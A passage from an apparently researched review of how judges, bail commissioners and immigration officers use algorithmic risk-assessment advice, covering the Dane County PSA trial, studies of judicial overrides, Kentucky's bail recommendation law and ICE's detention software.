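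### What changed when commissioners saw the advice

The researchers knew what the PSA recommended in every case, including those where the commissioner did not. The counts below are from an earlier version of the paper, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

| Recommendation and decision | Advice hidden (943 cases) | Advice shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
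| Both signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Recommendation cash bail, decision signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Recommendation signature bond, decision cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Total disagreement | 284 (30.1%) | 232 (24.5%) |

When commissioners were not shown the recommendation, about 70% of their decisions matched it anyway. Showing them the advice raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), so the true effect is probably between about 2 and 10 points. If seeing the advice never turned agreement into disagreement, commissioners followed it in roughly one in five of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. This limited deference doesn't look like wholesale automation bias.

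The advice changed who got cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. Commissioners gave 705 signature bonds in each group. Among defendants for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, the share who got it rose from 43% to 52% when commissioners saw the recommendation. Among those for whom it recommended a signature bond, the share who got cash bail fell from 15% to 11%.

The changes in false positives, false negatives and total errors were not statistically significant. The researchers also tested whether commissioners made more correct overrides, as they should if they use the advice well. For example, when the PSA recommends cash bail for a harmless person, a signature bond is a correct override. The frequency of these overrides did not change significantly either.

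This is weaker evidence against the PSA than it may seem. If commissioners changed about 5.6% of their decisions, the error rate could have moved by at most 5.6 points, even if every change had been right. Ben-Michael and colleagues call their estimates relatively precise, but a rough calculation from the counts above gives a 95% margin of about 7 points either way, assuming that a quarter of people on signature bonds were arrested again. Their adjustment for case characteristics would narrow that somewhat. With so few changed decisions, the interim data could rule out a large effect on accuracy but probably could not have revealed a modest one in either direction.

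The PSA had some effects that overall error rates do not capture. Greiner and colleagues found in the interim data that bail types and amounts varied less among cases with the PSA. They describe this effect as strong, unlike the mild shift towards the recommendations. A court might value that consistency for its own sake. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* summarises an earlier analysis, which found that the PSA led to more lenient decisions for women and had little effect on decisions for men. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for either sex, so it is unclear whether the leniency was an improvement.

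### The PSA and a language model without a judge

No defendant in the trial had bail set by the PSA alone, so its accuracy has to be inferred. When the PSA and the commissioner agree, they are both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the comparison between them. In the 195 cases where the PSA recommended cash bail and the commissioner, who had not seen the advice, gave a signature bond, the later record shows which was right. In the 89 cases where the PSA recommended a signature bond and the commissioner ordered cash bail, we don't know how many of the defendants were harmless, and it could be anywhere from none to all of them.

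Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate the comparison under both extremes and report the range between them. Randomisation helps to narrow the range. Commissioners who saw the advice gave more signature bonds to people for whom the PSA recommended one, so the cases with advice provide more evidence of how such people behave.

Even with this uncertainty, the PSA alone would have produced significantly more false positives than the commissioners did. The difference in false negatives was generally not significant. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, and commissioners without the advice ordered it in 25%, so always following the PSA would have been harsher. The finding was clearest for non-white defendants, for whom the PSA alone also had a significantly higher total error rate.

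According to the paper's abstract, replacing the judge with the PSA "yields worse classification performance". For new arrests in the whole sample, the data support this only if an unnecessary cash bail order is treated as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest. Below that weight the comparison is inconclusive, and the data do not favour the PSA at any weight between 0.01 and 100. The 2024 version also covers violent arrests, for which the commissioners perform better at any weight from 0.35 upwards, including when the two errors are weighted equally.

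The poor performance of such a simple tool is limited evidence about tools that use more information. In a study of another US court, discussed in the next section, an algorithm outperformed most judges.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, gave it the PSA's inputs for each defendant and asked for a 0 (release) or a 1 (cash bail) with reasons. Llama 3 was harsher than the commissioners in every subgroup and would have ordered substantially more unnecessary cash bail. This result was already in the paper's October 2024 version, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The researchers also left out the affidavit and the lawyers' arguments, and told the model to order cash bail if the risks were "too high" without specifying how high that was. The harshness may partly reflect the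 threshold the model happened to use.

### Two rules learned from the data

The PSA might help in some cases and hurt in others, with the effects cancelling out on average. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used the trial data to look for two rules, one for when a court should show the advice and one for when a judge should follow it. Each rule could use only the three PSA scores and could not reverse itself as a score rose. For example, if the first rule showed the advice at one score, it also had to show it at any higher score.

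The rule for when to show advice minimises the error rate, based on the same comparison of the two groups as before. It would show commissioners the PSA only when the defendant has the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court dates and new arrests. Compared with never showing the PSA, this would prevent about one wrong decision per 100 cases.

The rule for following advice is harder to estimate because it compares the commissioner with the PSA alone, and some relevant outcomes are missing. The researchers' cautious standard has a judge follow the PSA only if doing so beats the judge's own decision under the worst assumption about the missing outcomes. The rule again selected only defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores. Its worst-case gain was 0.004, or four decisions per 1,000.

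Both gains are small, as the paper acknowledges, and a court would be unwise to redesign its procedure around them. Showing advice selectively also creates a practical problem. In the trial, a coin flip decided whether a printout appeared, so commissioners could infer nothing about the defendant from its presence or absence. Under the learned rule, a printout would appear only for the highest-risk defendants. Commissioners would soon realise this and might treat a missing printout as a sign that the defendant was safe, so their decisions under the rule cannot be predicted from the trial data.

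### The final results

Without waiting for the results, the county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019) in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

The final report, which Danser and colleagues summarised in January 2024, covers the full 30 months of cases with two years of follow-up. The 2025 paper came out later but uses the smaller interim dataset. The final report confirms that the PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45% got a signature bond when the court had the PSA, compared with 58% when it did not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

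The change in decisions had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Violent arrests, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* repeated the researchers' conclusion that the PSA "failed to achieve hoped-for improvements", and noted that the study also found no harm.

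Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA did not predict well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But that comparison may understate how well the PSA predicts if commissioners kept the high scorers most likely to miss court in jail.

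The other explanation is that bail made little difference. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail. Suppose the PSA moves 13 of every 100 high scorers from a signature bond to cash bail, and this changes the behaviour of 5% of them. It would then prevent fewer than one arrest per 100 high scorers. An effect that small would be very hard to detect, even if every prediction were perfect.

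Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on a signature bond, even if that person would also be arrested again on cash bail. They acknowledge that this is an important limitation. Imai and colleagues point out that cash bail does not prevent every offence that a risk score predicts. If cash bail stops as few defendants from offending as the Dane County estimate suggests, a commissioner could become much better at identifying future offenders and still prevent very few offences.

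All this evidence comes from one county, and the paper's main results pool its commissioners as "the judge", so one person's habits could have a large influence. Imai and colleagues analyse a sister trial in four Utah counties, which is a useful comparison because its judges were much harsher than the PSA recommended. They decided on paper, with no hearing and no lawyers. Across 9,855 cases, judges disagreed with the recommendation 57.7% of the time when they did not see the PSA and 51.7% of the time when they did, almost the same shift as in Dane County. But in Utah, seeing the PSA made decisions more lenient overall, with releases without cash bail rising from 18.3% to 23.6%. Whether that was an improvement depends on how bad each outcome is considered to be. The worse cash bail is considered to be, the more often showing judges the PSA is the better choice in the analysis.

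## When judges override the advice

When shown the PSA's recommendation, Dane County's commissioners departed from it in about a quarter of cases, and the judges in the Utah trial did so in about half. An override improves a decision if the judge knows something relevant that the tool doesn't take into account, and makes it worse if the judge reacts to something irrelevant. In a study of bail in another US city, most judges' overrides made outcomes worse. In Virginia, many departures at sentencing seem to have had little to do with predicting crime.

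### Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; *Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) examines 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges receive a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. A new-arrest score of 6 produces a recommendation to detain, and any lower score produces a recommendation to release. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release. The recommendations still influenced them, as shown by the drop of nearly 14 percentage points in release rates at the score where the recommendation changes.

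A judge can have two quite different reasons for an override. Some judges agree with the algorithm about who is riskier but want to release more people, or fewer, than its cutoff allows. Others disagree about who is riskier, and only this disagreement tests their skill at prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 80% who have the lowest scores:

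$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$$

Here $R_j$ is the judge's release rate and $M_j$ is the misconduct rate, the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again before their case ends. $M_{\text{alg}}(R_j)$ is what the misconduct rate would have been if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A positive $\Delta_j$ means the judge's overrides made predictions worse.

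Court records contain $M_j$ but not $M_{\text{alg}}$, because the judge detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. Near-random assignment of defendants to judges offers a way around this selective labels problem. The court runs day and night with judges on rotation, so judges on comparable shifts see similar defendants, but these judges release different shares of them.

Suppose the algorithm would release everyone below a certain score. Judges who release 80% of these low scorers see a misconduct rate of 15%, and judges who release 90% see 14.5%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives 14%. At that rate no outcome is hidden by detention, so 14% estimates the misconduct rate for the whole group, including the people whom stricter judges detained. Repeating this at many cutoffs gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

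The findings depend on that extended line. If researchers ignored the random assignment and allowed for every possible outcome among detained defendants, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. But the line does not have to extend far, because many judges release nearly all low scorers. When Angelova and colleagues extended it only to the most lenient judge's release rate, and assumed the outcomes least favourable to their conclusion for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

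### Most overrides made predictions worse

On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. About 10% outperformed the algorithm, and judges who beat it on accuracy also tended to have smaller racial disparities.

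The comparison with random choice is the least certain of these results. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 100%. The 90% figure has a standard error of 6 points.

Judges may have done so badly because the defendants they jailed were no riskier than those they released. They released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If they had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. This implies a rate of roughly 9% for the jailed defendants, lower than for those released. The margin of error is wide enough that the two groups may have been equally risky, but even then the judges' choices would have been no better than random. Releasing everyone would lower the misconduct rate but increase the number of people who commit misconduct. Out of every 100 defendants, 17 more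 would go free, and one or two more would miss court or be arrested again.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether the judges were better at preventing the outcomes they cared about most. They counted only missed hearings, only new arrests and only violent arrests, and found similar results. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A machine-learning model trained on the same factors as the city's points-based tool did slightly better than the tool, and 95% of judges did worse than the model.

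### What the better judges used

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often for people with similar scores and records. A court therefore could not use override rates to tell which judges to trust. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict performance either. Only a past career in law enforcement did, and judges with that background were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

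The difference seems to come from how judges used information the algorithm lacks. Worse judges were much less likely to release people with an out-of-state address or no telephone number, although neither fact helps much in predicting risk. They were also more likely than better judges to release people whose reports listed an aggravating factor, such as a threat to the community, even though such factors predict misconduct.

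Worse judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just handled the case of someone newly arrested for a homicide or another serious violent felony while on pretrial release. These judges had usually not released that person themselves, and the event gave them almost no information about the next defendant. Yet their release rates for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 points over the next four shifts before recovering. The rate fell by 5.6 points among the worse judges and did not change among the better ones. The drop mainly affected people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and it was 10 points for non-white defendants but less than 1 point for white defendants.

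In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and a defendant's finances when deciding whether to set money bail, while the worse ones said they gave more weight to race. The court data are consistent with these answers. For defendants with the same score, worse judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail. Better judges were about 9 percentage points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision.

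That pattern allows another explanation for the better judges' results. Someone who gets drug treatment may come to court because of the treatment. A judge who orders treatment would then see less misconduct among defendants without being any better at predicting who is dangerous. The court benefits either way, but giving the algorithm the same facts would reproduce that benefit only if better prediction caused it.

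The two groups are also less distinct than their labels imply. Results for individual judges are noisy, so Angelova and colleagues placed a judge in the better group if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. Even a judge with an 80% chance of doing worse would qualify. Still, the better group as a whole beat the algorithm by 1.5 points, while the other group fell short by 3.5. Judges' performance in the first half of the period also predicted their performance in the second, which luck alone would not produce.

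### Virginia judges had other aims

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city may legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges have several aims, so they may override the advice for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examines what happened when Virginia added risk scores to its felony sentencing guidelines. The figures below are from a 2019 version of the paper.

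From July 2002, court staff scored people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no violent convictions and for whom the guidelines recommended jail or prison. The cutoff was meant to pick out the 25% with the lowest risk, and a tick on the front sheet recommended them for "Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. The tick affected sentences: people who just missed it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up than people who just got it, and their sentences were about 23% longer. But judges followed only 44% of the recommendations to divert someone. Prosecutors share responsibility for that figure, since nearly nine in ten felony convictions came from guilty pleas, often with an agreed sentence.

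Judges departed from the advice in systematic ways. Among defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert those under 23 than older ones. They were also more likely to divert women and people without a job. Among defendants without a tick, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert black defendants than white ones.

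To test whether judges saw risks that the score missed, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score with machine learning. It did not predict when judges would depart from the official one. This suggests that judges were not correcting the tool's errors, although the second score also relied on court records and could not reflect what a judge noticed in the courtroom.

The age pattern more likely arises because judges consider young offenders less to blame. The tool instead counted youth against them, adding 13 points to the score for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more previous adult incarcerations. Judges may also have felt sympathy for people who sold drugs or stole because they had no work. No legitimate aim of sentencing explains the difference by race.

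Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, even though the tool could only recommend leniency. Judges apparently treated the lack of a recommendation as a reason to be harsher, and this offset the extra diversions. A separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range, yet after Virginia introduced it, people convicted of rape became 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges some protection from criticism if someone they sentenced leniently reoffended.

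Safety did not improve, partly because judges were lenient towards young people, even though youth is one of the strongest predictors of crime. The scores' limited predictive power also contributed. The official score separated higher-risk from lower-risk people, but even the machine-learning score explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

Judges used the tool less over time. In the early years they diverted 45% to 50% of the people it recommended for diversion, but later only 35% to 40%. The gap in sentences between people just above and just below the cutoff was largest in the first two years. It then shrank, and in most later periods it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Judges may have found the tool unhelpful, or the effects of novelty and training may have worn off.

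Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool's advice. In the simulation, everyone with a tick avoided jail and everyone else got the typical sentence for their score and guideline range. In reality, the tool made defendants under 23 about 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison, relative to older defendants, and increased their relative sentence length by 12%. If judges had always followed the advice, those increases would have been 15 points and around half. The 2024 article concludes that strict adherence would also have reduced incarceration overall. The simulation leaves out the effect on crime, because that would require guessing what people in prison would have done if free, so a legislature can't use it to judge how much safer the public would be.

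Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges' reluctance to jail young people also affects bail decisions, even where the law allows judges to consider only risk. If so, some apparent prediction errors in bail studies are deliberate leniency. Angelova and colleagues partly answer this by also comparing judges with the algorithm separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every subgroup, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Leniency towards young defendants can explain why a judge releases many of them, but not why the judge is worse at choosing which ones to release.

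### Pennsylvania judges had no use for the output

Judges made little use of the sentencing tool that Pennsylvania introduced in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges about the tool. Only two regularly consulted it, and neither could recall a case in which it had changed what they did. The state sentencing commission's own figures also showed no effect.

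The tool had become very weak by the time it reached the courts. An earlier design showed judges a risk score and how the defendant compared with others. After years of public objections, mainly about racial bias, the commission removed both. The final version prints "Additional Information" on the guideline form if the defendant's risk is low or high. This is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, a background investigation that might show that the defendant is a good candidate for an alternative to prison.

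Some judges were already in the habit of ordering these reports for every trial case, while others almost never ordered them. Nearly half said the reports did not help, often because they could learn the same things by talking to the defendant. A report could also take 60 days or more, and one judge refused to keep someone in jail for another eight weeks "because some computer program said so". Many judges did not know where the message appeared. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether the tool was in use in their county.

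General distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore a defendant's humanity, and some feared racial bias. But a small majority supported risk assessment at some stage of the criminal process, and many wanted more data, such as how different sentences affect reoffending. One judge, a self-described "cheerleader" for risk assessment, preferred a more detailed instrument that the county already used. Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached took part. They were probably more interested in such tools than average, so the other judges may neglect them even more.

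### Which overrides count as algorithm aversion

Some writers use "algorithm aversion" for any preference for human judgment. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that people sometimes prefer a human when the algorithm is more accurate, when nobody knows which is more accurate, or when the human is better. Strictly speaking, a preference for human judgment is aversion only when that judgment is no more accurate than the algorithm. A motive that counts as aversion in one judge can therefore be sensible in another who is more accurate than the algorithm.

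**Distrust after seeing errors.** In forecasting experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people forgive a human adviser's mistake more readily than an algorithm's. In bail decisions, this would turn judges against advice to release in particular, because they can't see when advice to detain was wrong. Their distrust counts as aversion if the tool still predicts better than they do. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city became harsher for a time after a shocking case, which fits this pattern, though they may only have become more afraid of defendants, without thinking about the algorithm.

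**Loss of agency.** Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of someone who enjoys planning a holiday and does so even though an algorithm would choose better. The planner lives with the consequences of a worse choice, but when a judge rejects accurate advice to stay in control, the consequences fall on the defendant and the public. One judge told Pruss that they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot". Some people also feel that only a human should decide whether to jail someone. That feeling is a good reason to leave the decision with the judge, but it does not justify ignoring accurate information.

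**Claims of unique skill.** Experts may believe they know things no algorithm could, or find it painful to admit otherwise. Seven of the Pennsylvania judges considered their own sentencing better than other judges'. In the mid-Atlantic city, roughly one judge in ten would have been right to trust their own predictions over the algorithm's, while the same confidence in the other nine would be algorithm aversion. Judges cannot easily tell which group they belong to, because the outcomes that would show it are partly hidden and years of experience don't indicate it.

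A judge who respects the algorithm may still override it because an out-of-state address seems alarming. This counts as algorithm aversion, since the judge discounts more accurate advice, but the cause is a mistaken belief about addresses. Correcting that belief would probably help more than urging the judge to trust algorithms.

Virginia judges who were lenient with young offenders because they considered them less blameworthy were not showing algorithm aversion. They were weighing blame as well as risk, so they could accept the tool's prediction and still reject its recommendation. Better evidence of the tool's accuracy would give them no reason to change their decisions.

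Pruss describes Pennsylvania judges' neglect of the tool as algorithm aversion with organisational causes. Most of it was not aversion in the strict sense, because the judges were not rejecting a judgment more accurate than their own. The tool's advice was to consider ordering a report that many of them had good reason to think would be useless.

### Why the algorithm beat most judges in one city but not in Dane County

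In Dane County, applying the PSA automatically would have produced more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners ordered, without reducing total errors. In the mid-Atlantic city, an equally simple points-based tool outperformed nine in ten judges. These results are compatible because the studies differ in almost everything that affects the comparison.

The most important difference is the cutoff. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the commissioners with the recommendations that Dane County's framework actually produced, which called for cash bail more often than the commissioners ordered it. A tool can be better than a judge at ranking people by risk and still lose this kind of contest because its cutoff is too strict. Suppose 15 of 100 defendants would offend if released:

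| | Detained | Harmless people detained | Offenders released | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Tool at its own cutoff | 40 | 27 | 2 | 29 |
| Tool at the judge's release rate | 20 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

At its own cutoff, the tool makes 10 more errors than the judge. At the judge's release rate, it makes 4 fewer.

The table also shows why the result in Dane County depended on how bad unnecessary cash bail is, while the mid-Atlantic study could rank judges without settling that question. If detaining a harmless person is only a tenth as bad as releasing an offender, the judge's errors add up to 7 + 1.2 = 8.2 and the stricter tool's to 2 + 2.7 = 4.7, so the tool does better after all. When the judge and the tool both detain 20 people, every extra offender the tool detains takes the place of a harmless person. Both kinds of error then fall together, so the tool does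 better whatever weight each error is given.

The studies also define the decision and the outcome differently. Someone who pays $500 and goes home counts as released in the mid-Atlantic study but as restricted in the Dane County study. The main outcome in the Dane County study was a new arrest, whereas the mid-Atlantic study also counted missed hearings.

The tools and the judges' information differed too. The mid-Atlantic tool was developed from the city's own defendants and updated several times, while the PSA was developed from national data and may have predicted poorly in Dane County. Dane County's commissioners also had more information beyond the algorithm's, because they read a police affidavit and heard from both sides before deciding. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city usually made up their minds from the risk report before the hearing. Prosecutors almost never attended and public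 defenders said little, so those judges had few chances to learn anything useful that the algorithm had not already taken into account.

Nobody has separated the effects of these differences. But a strict cutoff cannot have worsened the mid-Atlantic tool's results, because the tool recommended detaining about 16% of defendants and the judges detained 17%. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were much harsher than the commissioners' decisions, so its poor results may reflect the county's framework as much as the PSA's ability to rank defendants by risk.

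## When judges and officials follow the advice too readily

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on judges and risk scores and concluded that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance", which they say should ease lawyers' fears of automation bias. They point out that the Dane County trial found no significant change in errors, that judges often override recommendations, and that Virginia's tool lost influence over time. In one laboratory experiment they cite, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

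These findings show that judges don't defer to every recommendation, but they don't establish that judges rarely follow wrong advice. A judge who overrides half of all recommendations may still accept wrong ones in the other half. An average effect of zero can also result from errors that cancel out.

The review also covers only risk scores, mostly in US criminal courts. It leaves out generated text, so it has no bearing on the false citations that have appeared in court orders. It doesn't cite two studies, one of bail judges in Kentucky and one of US immigration officers, in which a change to the advice had a large effect on decisions.

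### A new recommendation in Kentucky

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers cannot tell which one changed the judges' decisions. Kentucky introduced them separately. In early 2011, a pretrial officer employed by the court would phone a judge within 24 hours of a defendant's arrival in jail, describe the person and the alleged offence, and get a bail decision in a few minutes. The officer could also mention a risk level from a checklist, where 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

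On 8 June 2011 a state law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. Judges who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 of these decisions, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group because anything that made Kentucky's judges more lenient in general should have helped those defendants too. Before the law, judges released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. After it, that rate rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half.

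A second comparison is limited to defendants close to the line between moderate and high risk. After the law, defendants just below the line were 12.7 points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. The recommendation accounts for only part of this gap, because defendants above the line also carried the label "high" and more often had a felony conviction. Both differences existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 points as the effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants just above the line avoided money bail, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

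The law also made discussing the risk level compulsory rather than optional, so some judges may have been reacting to a level they would not have heard before. To estimate how many, Albright used the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Being on the low side raised the chance of avoiding money bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If judges react to the label equally whenever they hear it, they were already using it in about 7.9/9.9 = 80% of cases before the law. Allowing for the other 20% reduces the effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points, or 30% to 40%. That range doesn't include sampling error, and the data from before the law cover less than three months, so the true effect could easily lie outside it.

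A simpler check supports the same conclusion. Some defendants faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors, so judges could see without a checklist that they were low-risk. Judges released 66% of these defendants without money bail before the law, and that share rose by about 15 percentage points after it.

The Kentucky results contradict the view that advice has only modest effects on judges, but Kentucky's judges were not unusually deferential. Before the law, they set money bail for 69% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. That share fell by 15 points, so they changed about 22% of those decisions, assuming the recommendation never made a judge harsher. In Dane County, commissioners changed roughly 20% of the decisions that would otherwise have conflicted with the PSA. The overall effect was larger in Kentucky because the legislature's advice conflicted with far more of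 the decisions judges were already making.

### How a recommendation can shield a judge from blame

If judges already knew the risk level, a recommendation based on it gave them no new information about the defendant. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed how much blame a judge would face for a mistake. When someone released without money bail commits a crime, the public can see the judge's error. After the law took effect, the judge could reply that the legislature had recommended release.

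In a simplified form of Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

$$p \times B > q \times K$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the defendant will offend or miss court if released without money bail, and $B$ is the blame the judge would then face. $q$ is the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and $K$ is the burden on the judge of jailing someone. Suppose $q$ is 40%, $K$ is 3 and $B$ is 10. The judge then sets money bail for anyone whose risk is above 12%. If the recommendation halves the blame to 5, the cutoff rises to 24%. A defendant with a 20% risk is now released without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk has not changed.

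A recommendation to detain would have the opposite effect, because a judge who ignored it would have less excuse if the release went badly. Albright gives the example of a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for removal after a man freed on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics objected partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data fit this explanation, but they also fit others. They suggest that recommendations do more than supply information, but judges may have followed them out of respect for the legislature, or because agreeing was slightly less trouble than giving a reason. Blame also can't fully explain how judges treat advice. If it did, judges would rarely reject a recommendation to detain, yet those in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of them.

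Even if the shield works as Albright suggests, its influence isn't necessarily harmful. Before the law took effect, a third of the people with a misdemeanour charge and no risk factors had to post money bail. Recommending their release probably corrected more mistakes than it caused. The argument that judges relied too much on the recommendations is stronger near the cutoff, where defendants with 13 points were recommended for leniency and those with 14 were not, although the two groups posed almost the same risk. But Albright's data cover bail decisions and not what defendants did afterwards, so they can't establish whether the extra releases were mistakes. Many judges also continued to resist the recommendations, and roughly half of the defendants recommended for release without money bail still had to post it.

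### Immigration officers and a tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses software to advise its officers on whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed. Until 5 June 2017 the software could recommend detention, recommend release or refer the case to a supervisor. ICE then removed the option of recommending release and cut referrals by two-thirds. From that day the software recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten.

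In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions on either side of the change and found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. Officers overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to reverse the releases that officers did order.

People arrested on 6 June were presumably no more dangerous than those arrested on 4 June. If the software now recommended detention for nearly everyone, an officer could learn very little about any one person from its recommendation. An officer who adjusted to this would have begun to override it much more often. In Kentucky, a new recommendation changed about a fifth of the decisions that conflicted with it. At ICE, roughly half of the people who would have been released under the old software no longer were. The comparison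 is rough, since the ICE figure includes reversals by supervisors, and Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from that of simultaneous changes to the flight-risk scores.

Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence may explain why they almost never rejected advice to detain. A bail judge can depart from a recommendation without asking anyone, but an ICE officer answers to a supervisor who can overturn a release and may remember who ordered it. An officer who expects to be overruled has little reason to look for evidence that the software is wrong. But ICE also differs from a bail court in many other ways, including its enforcement mission and the political pressure it faces, and no researcher has varied officers' independence while holding those constant.

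It is also unclear how much officers deferred to the software and how much the software was adjusted to match their decisions. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million ICE detention cases from 2012 to 2016 and concluded that officers' preferences helped explain earlier changes to the tool. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, obtained the algorithm and argue that political preferences drove its recommendations more than risk did. When managers adjust a tool to match what officers already do, officers agree with it more often even if none of them defers to it. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* describes officers in the New York City area routinely detaining low-risk people, which looks more like a detention policy than excessive trust in software.

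The direction of officers' overrides suggests the same conclusion. In the table, advice is lenient if it favours release, a signature bond or an alternative to prison. For Virginia, advice is severe if the tool did not recommend an alternative to prison.

| Decision-makers | Overrode lenient advice | Overrode severe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail judges, mid-Atlantic city | 12% | 54% |
| Bail commissioners, Dane County | 11% | 48% |
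| Sentencing judges, Virginia | over half | 27% |
| ICE officers | well over half | almost never |

While the software still recommended some releases, ICE officers rejected most of those recommendations. They deferred to it only when it recommended detention. Officers were probably accepting advice that suited the agency's aims and rejecting advice that did not, rather than showing automation bias.

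### Following the advice that fits

People follow advice more readily when it matches what they already believe, a tendency that psychologists and public administration researchers call selective adherence. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this and for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert.

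In the first experiment, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc interpret as a lack of automation bias. But this comparison tests only whether people give advice more weight when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm. It would not detect participants who over-relied on both sources, accepting a poor prediction from either one despite good evidence against it.

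The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no difference whether the prediction came from a person or an algorithm. A court could therefore adopt a tool that treats every group alike and still get unequal decisions, if judges accept its warnings about some groups more readily than those about others.

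Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited Dutch civil servants for their third experiment, shortly after a scandal in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The civil servants showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may have differed from the earlier participants even without the scandal, and some may have guessed the experiment's purpose after months of news coverage.

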